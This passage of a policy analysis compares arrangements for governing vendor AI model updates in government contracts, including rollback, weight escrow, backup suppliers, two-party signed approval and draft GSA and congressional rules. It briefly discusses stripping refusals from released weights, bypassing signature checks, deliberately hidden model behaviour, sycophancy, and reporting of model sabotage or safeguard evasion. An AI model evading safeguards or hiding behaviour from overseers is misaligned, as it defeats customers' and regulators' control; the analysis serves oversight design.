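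A right to roll back can also conflict with the vendor's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new filter against a technique for extracting exploit code. A customer with an unrestricted right to earlier versions could have asked for the June system, which lacked the filter. Vendors will probably want an exception for such fixes. The customer then needs the exception to be defined narrowly, or the vendor could use it for any change it calls a safety fix.

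Rollback is also useless against a fault that the old version shares.

### Escrow of weights and code

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits a copy of its product with a neutral company, which releases the copy to the customer if events specified in the contract occur. Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the deposit would include the weights, the software that runs them, the standing instructions and filters, and preferably a set of tests. The contract might require release if the vendor closes, stops supporting the version or leaves a hosted service down for more than three days.

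Whether escrow works depends largely on the choice of these events, called triggers. A three-day service outage is harder to dispute than a failure to "provide adequate support", which a vendor can contest for months. The contract can also require the escrow company to release the copy first and leave any dispute to an arbitrator afterwards.

An old or incomplete deposit may not run, so the escrow company should load each new deposit onto suitable machines and compare its answers to a fixed set of questions with the live system's. After the escrow company releases a deposit, the customer still needs chips, engineers, a license to run and modify the copy and, for classified work, an approved network. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, and a customer with no machines ready could have spent that whole time setting up its copy.

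If the US government forbids a vendor to serve foreign customers, it could also forbid an American escrow company to send them the weights. Storing the weights abroad would avoid a last-minute transfer, but the vendor would have to export its most valuable asset before anything had gone wrong.

Vendors have other reasons to resist providing a copy of a model's weights. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a customer that receives the weights can train away the model's refusals. Escrow at least keeps the copy sealed in normal times, so a vendor that would refuse to hand over the weights immediately might still accept escrow.

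US procurement policy gives agencies some support for asking vendors for escrow. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo, tells agencies to make sure that the components needed to run and monitor an AI system stay available for as long as necessary, but it does not mention escrow. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many shared federal contracts, proposed an AI contract clause in June 2026. The clause would not require contractors to disclose weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency that wants escrow would probably have to negotiate it separately.

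### Interchangeable suppliers

A customer with two suitable suppliers can switch if one makes a harmful change or cuts off service, without needing either supplier's model weights. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Several of the eight are mainly chip or cloud companies, so the agreements do not provide eight interchangeable models.

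Two models are interchangeable only if the customer has tested both on its own work and prepared instructions that suit each. An adapter trained for one model won't work with another, but the customer can reuse the training examples and tests, so it should own them. The customer should also send the backup model some real work every week to find problems, such as files it can't read, before a shut-off.

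If one company's platform holds the data and connects it to every model, the customer can replace any model and still be unable to leave the platform. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee the data systems that military AI draws on, though they accept that this would cost more at first.

The budget office's memo requires agencies to include protections against vendor lock-in in their AI contracts, where applicable. These can include the transfer of knowledge, data and models, rights to models produced under the contract, and clear pricing. GSA's more detailed proposed clause would require contractors to let agencies export their data, including the history of their exchanges with the model, in open or standard formats. It would also bar contractors from imposing extra costs that materially impair a move to another service.

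Vendors object to the rule because of its costs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors should be able to recover the legitimate costs of exporting data. It also objects to rebuilding large software platforms merely because they contain a language model. Someone has to pay for this work, but a vendor that can set the price when the customer wants to leave can charge enough to keep the customer from leaving. Agreeing on the price at the start would address both concerns.

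Having several suppliers protects the customer only if they don't fail together. Two models may run in the same cloud, or a government order may cover both. Having several suppliers also doesn't limit misuse, because a customer that one company refuses can turn to another.

### Approval by both parties

Under two-party approval, a change takes effect only after both the vendor and the customer agree to it. They can enforce this with digital signatures, which show who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The system loads new weights only if both signatures are valid, and it can check them without a network connection. Claude Gov comes close to this arrangement, because Anthropic has to supply each new version and the Pentagon has to approve it.

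Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor and the customer would each approve 1% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, both would approve 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of them. Out of 10,000 harmful changes, a single approver would on average let through 100, while requiring both to approve would let through one.

The second approval also slows down good changes. If each party independently delays 10% of urgent fixes, the chance that neither delays a given fix is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance of a delay therefore rises from 10% with one approver to 19% with two.

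Whether a second approver is worthwhile depends on how much damage harmful changes and delayed fixes do. Suppose a vendor proposes 1,000 changes over several years, of which ten are harmful and 50 are urgent fixes. Adding a second approver prevents about 0.1 harmful changes on average and delays 4.5 more fixes. It is then worthwhile only if a harmful change does at least 45 times as much damage as a delayed fix. That is plausible for a model that helps select targets but much less so for one that drafts letters.

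The parties' errors are unlikely to be independent. If the customer relies mostly on the vendor's test report, it will tend to miss whatever the vendor missed. If each party errs with probability *p*, the chance that both err is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. *r* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the parties always err together.

| Correlation between the parties' errors | Harmful changes that both approve | Urgent fixes that at least one delays |
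|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, about 11 times as many harmful changes get through as if the errors were independent, though the second approver still stops 89% of the harmful changes that the first misses. If the correlation is 1, the second approver adds no protection or delay.

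The two parties' errors may also be correlated to different degrees for harmful changes and for delays. Both parties might rely on the same tests and so miss the same harm, while their offices cause delays for unrelated reasons. If the correlation were 0.5 for harmful changes and 0 for delays, a harmful change would have to do about 91 times as much damage as a delayed fix to justify the second approval.

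If the vendor makes a harmful change on purpose, its own approval is no protection. Only the customer can then catch the change, and its chance of missing a deliberately hidden behavior is probably far higher than 1%. The customer can judge the change more independently by using its own testers and test cases, but this takes time that it may not have when a fix is urgent.

The parties can reduce delay by requiring different approvals for different actions. They might require both to approve a new version but let the customer alone return to an approved version or turn the system off. Restoring a version that both have tested is less risky than installing an untested one. They could also let the vendor add a filter without approval, as long as it expires after a few days unless the customer renews it. An army might refuse even this, because a filter can block a legitimate request during an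 operation.

Two-party approval can also restrain the customer, which needs the vendor's signature to install a version with weaker safeguards. But a customer that administers its own machines may be able to remove the signature check, and the vendor might never find out.

### What buyers and lawmakers are writing down

The budget office's memo is the most settled of the current US texts. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals from that date. Where practicable, agencies must test AI products before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep evaluating the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own test data, which should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor.

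The memo is weaker on new versions, where it only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll it back if it fails. It asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. It suggests that agencies decide in advance what would make them retire a system, but has no rule on when a vendor may disable one. It also excludes AI in national security systems, so it did not cover the classified deployments at the center of the Anthropic dispute.

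GSA's clause would make more of this obligatory. The first full draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to provide a successor model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. GSA replaced that draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The new notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), presented the text as a draft for feedback before any further action, such as formal rulemaking.

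The June draft requires 30 days' written notice before a planned material change, including the replacement of a model or its developer. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes two shorter deadlines. If a contractor finds that a change has increased bias, weakened safeguards or made answers worse, it has seven days to report the problem. In an emergency, the contractor must notify the agency immediately and then explain how it can repair or reverse the change. A vendor could therefore withdraw a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o without waiting a month.

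Under these rules, the agency gets a warning about a model change but can't veto it. The agency can test the successor model and suspend use if it performs badly, but the clause, as Letson and colleagues describe it, doesn't oblige the vendor to keep the old model running until the agency is satisfied. GSA could run its own automated tests without revealing them to the contractor, which would make its judgment more independent of the vendor's.

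The clause would also restrict the vendor's power to refuse government use of its model. It would give the government an irrevocable license to use the model for the work defined in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The model could not refuse a request because of the contractor's discretionary policies, but the government could not use this rule to demand retraining or changes to the weights. The rule would therefore cover filters and usage policies, but refusals learned in training could remain. If a vendor cut off a hosted model, the license would give the agency a legal claim but would not keep the model running.

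Contractors' main complaint is that they can't report changes they don't know about. A company that resells another company's model may get no advance notice of changes. The procurement coalition says major AI providers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, and it asks GSA to excuse contractors whose suppliers won't cooperate. BSA, a software industry group, has also asked for changes to the notice rules.

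The complaint is fair, but a broad excuse would leave agencies uninformed whenever the contractor is. The coalition proposes a better alternative, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts. The government has more bargaining power than a small reseller, and the notice would come from the company that makes the change.

The military has no equivalent of the GSA clause, but a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to report more to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which Vincent reported on October 8. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions.

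Those companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, along with any sabotage, evasion of safeguards or unprompted action by a model. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior after discovering that it is material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

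Vincent describes duties to report security problems and dangerous behavior, but no right to approve, test or shut off each new version. A routine update that made a model's summaries worse might never have to be reported. But the disclosures would help guard against hidden changes by insiders, which acceptance tests handle badly. With a list of the people who can alter the weights, investigators could more easily look for an insider before a hidden change reaches the customer.

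A separate House bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). If the bill became law, military and infrastructure customers would need to know whether an order would exempt them or give them time to switch to another system.

### How the arrangements compare

A customer can combine these arrangements. For example, a utility could stay on one version, approve narrow changes in advance and keep a second supplier ready. The table lists each arrangement separately, including advance notice of the kind in GSA's draft.

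| Arrangement | Blocks a harmful vendor change? | Permits an urgent fix? | Works when disconnected? | Limits misuse by the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved in advance | Only if the change falls outside the plan or fails its tests | Yes, if the plan covers the fix | Yes, but the customer must install the new version | Only if the plan protects the safeguards |
| Fixed version with customer approval and rollback | Yes, if the customer's tests reveal the harm | Rollback is quick, but a new version needs approval | Yes | Only through limits in the installed version |
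| Escrow | No | Slowly, and only after a release | Yes, once the customer has a working copy | No, the customer may be able to remove refusals |
| Interchangeable suppliers | No, but the customer can switch | Yes, by switching, unless both models share the fault | Yes, if both models are installed locally | No, the customer can avoid a supplier that refuses |
| Two-party approval | Yes, unless both parties miss the harm | Yes, but with more risk of delay | Yes, if the system checks the signatures itself | Partly, if the customer cannot bypass the check |
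| Advance notice | No, but the customer has time to test or stop using the model | Yes, with immediate notice | Adds little, because the vendor cannot change the installed copy | No |
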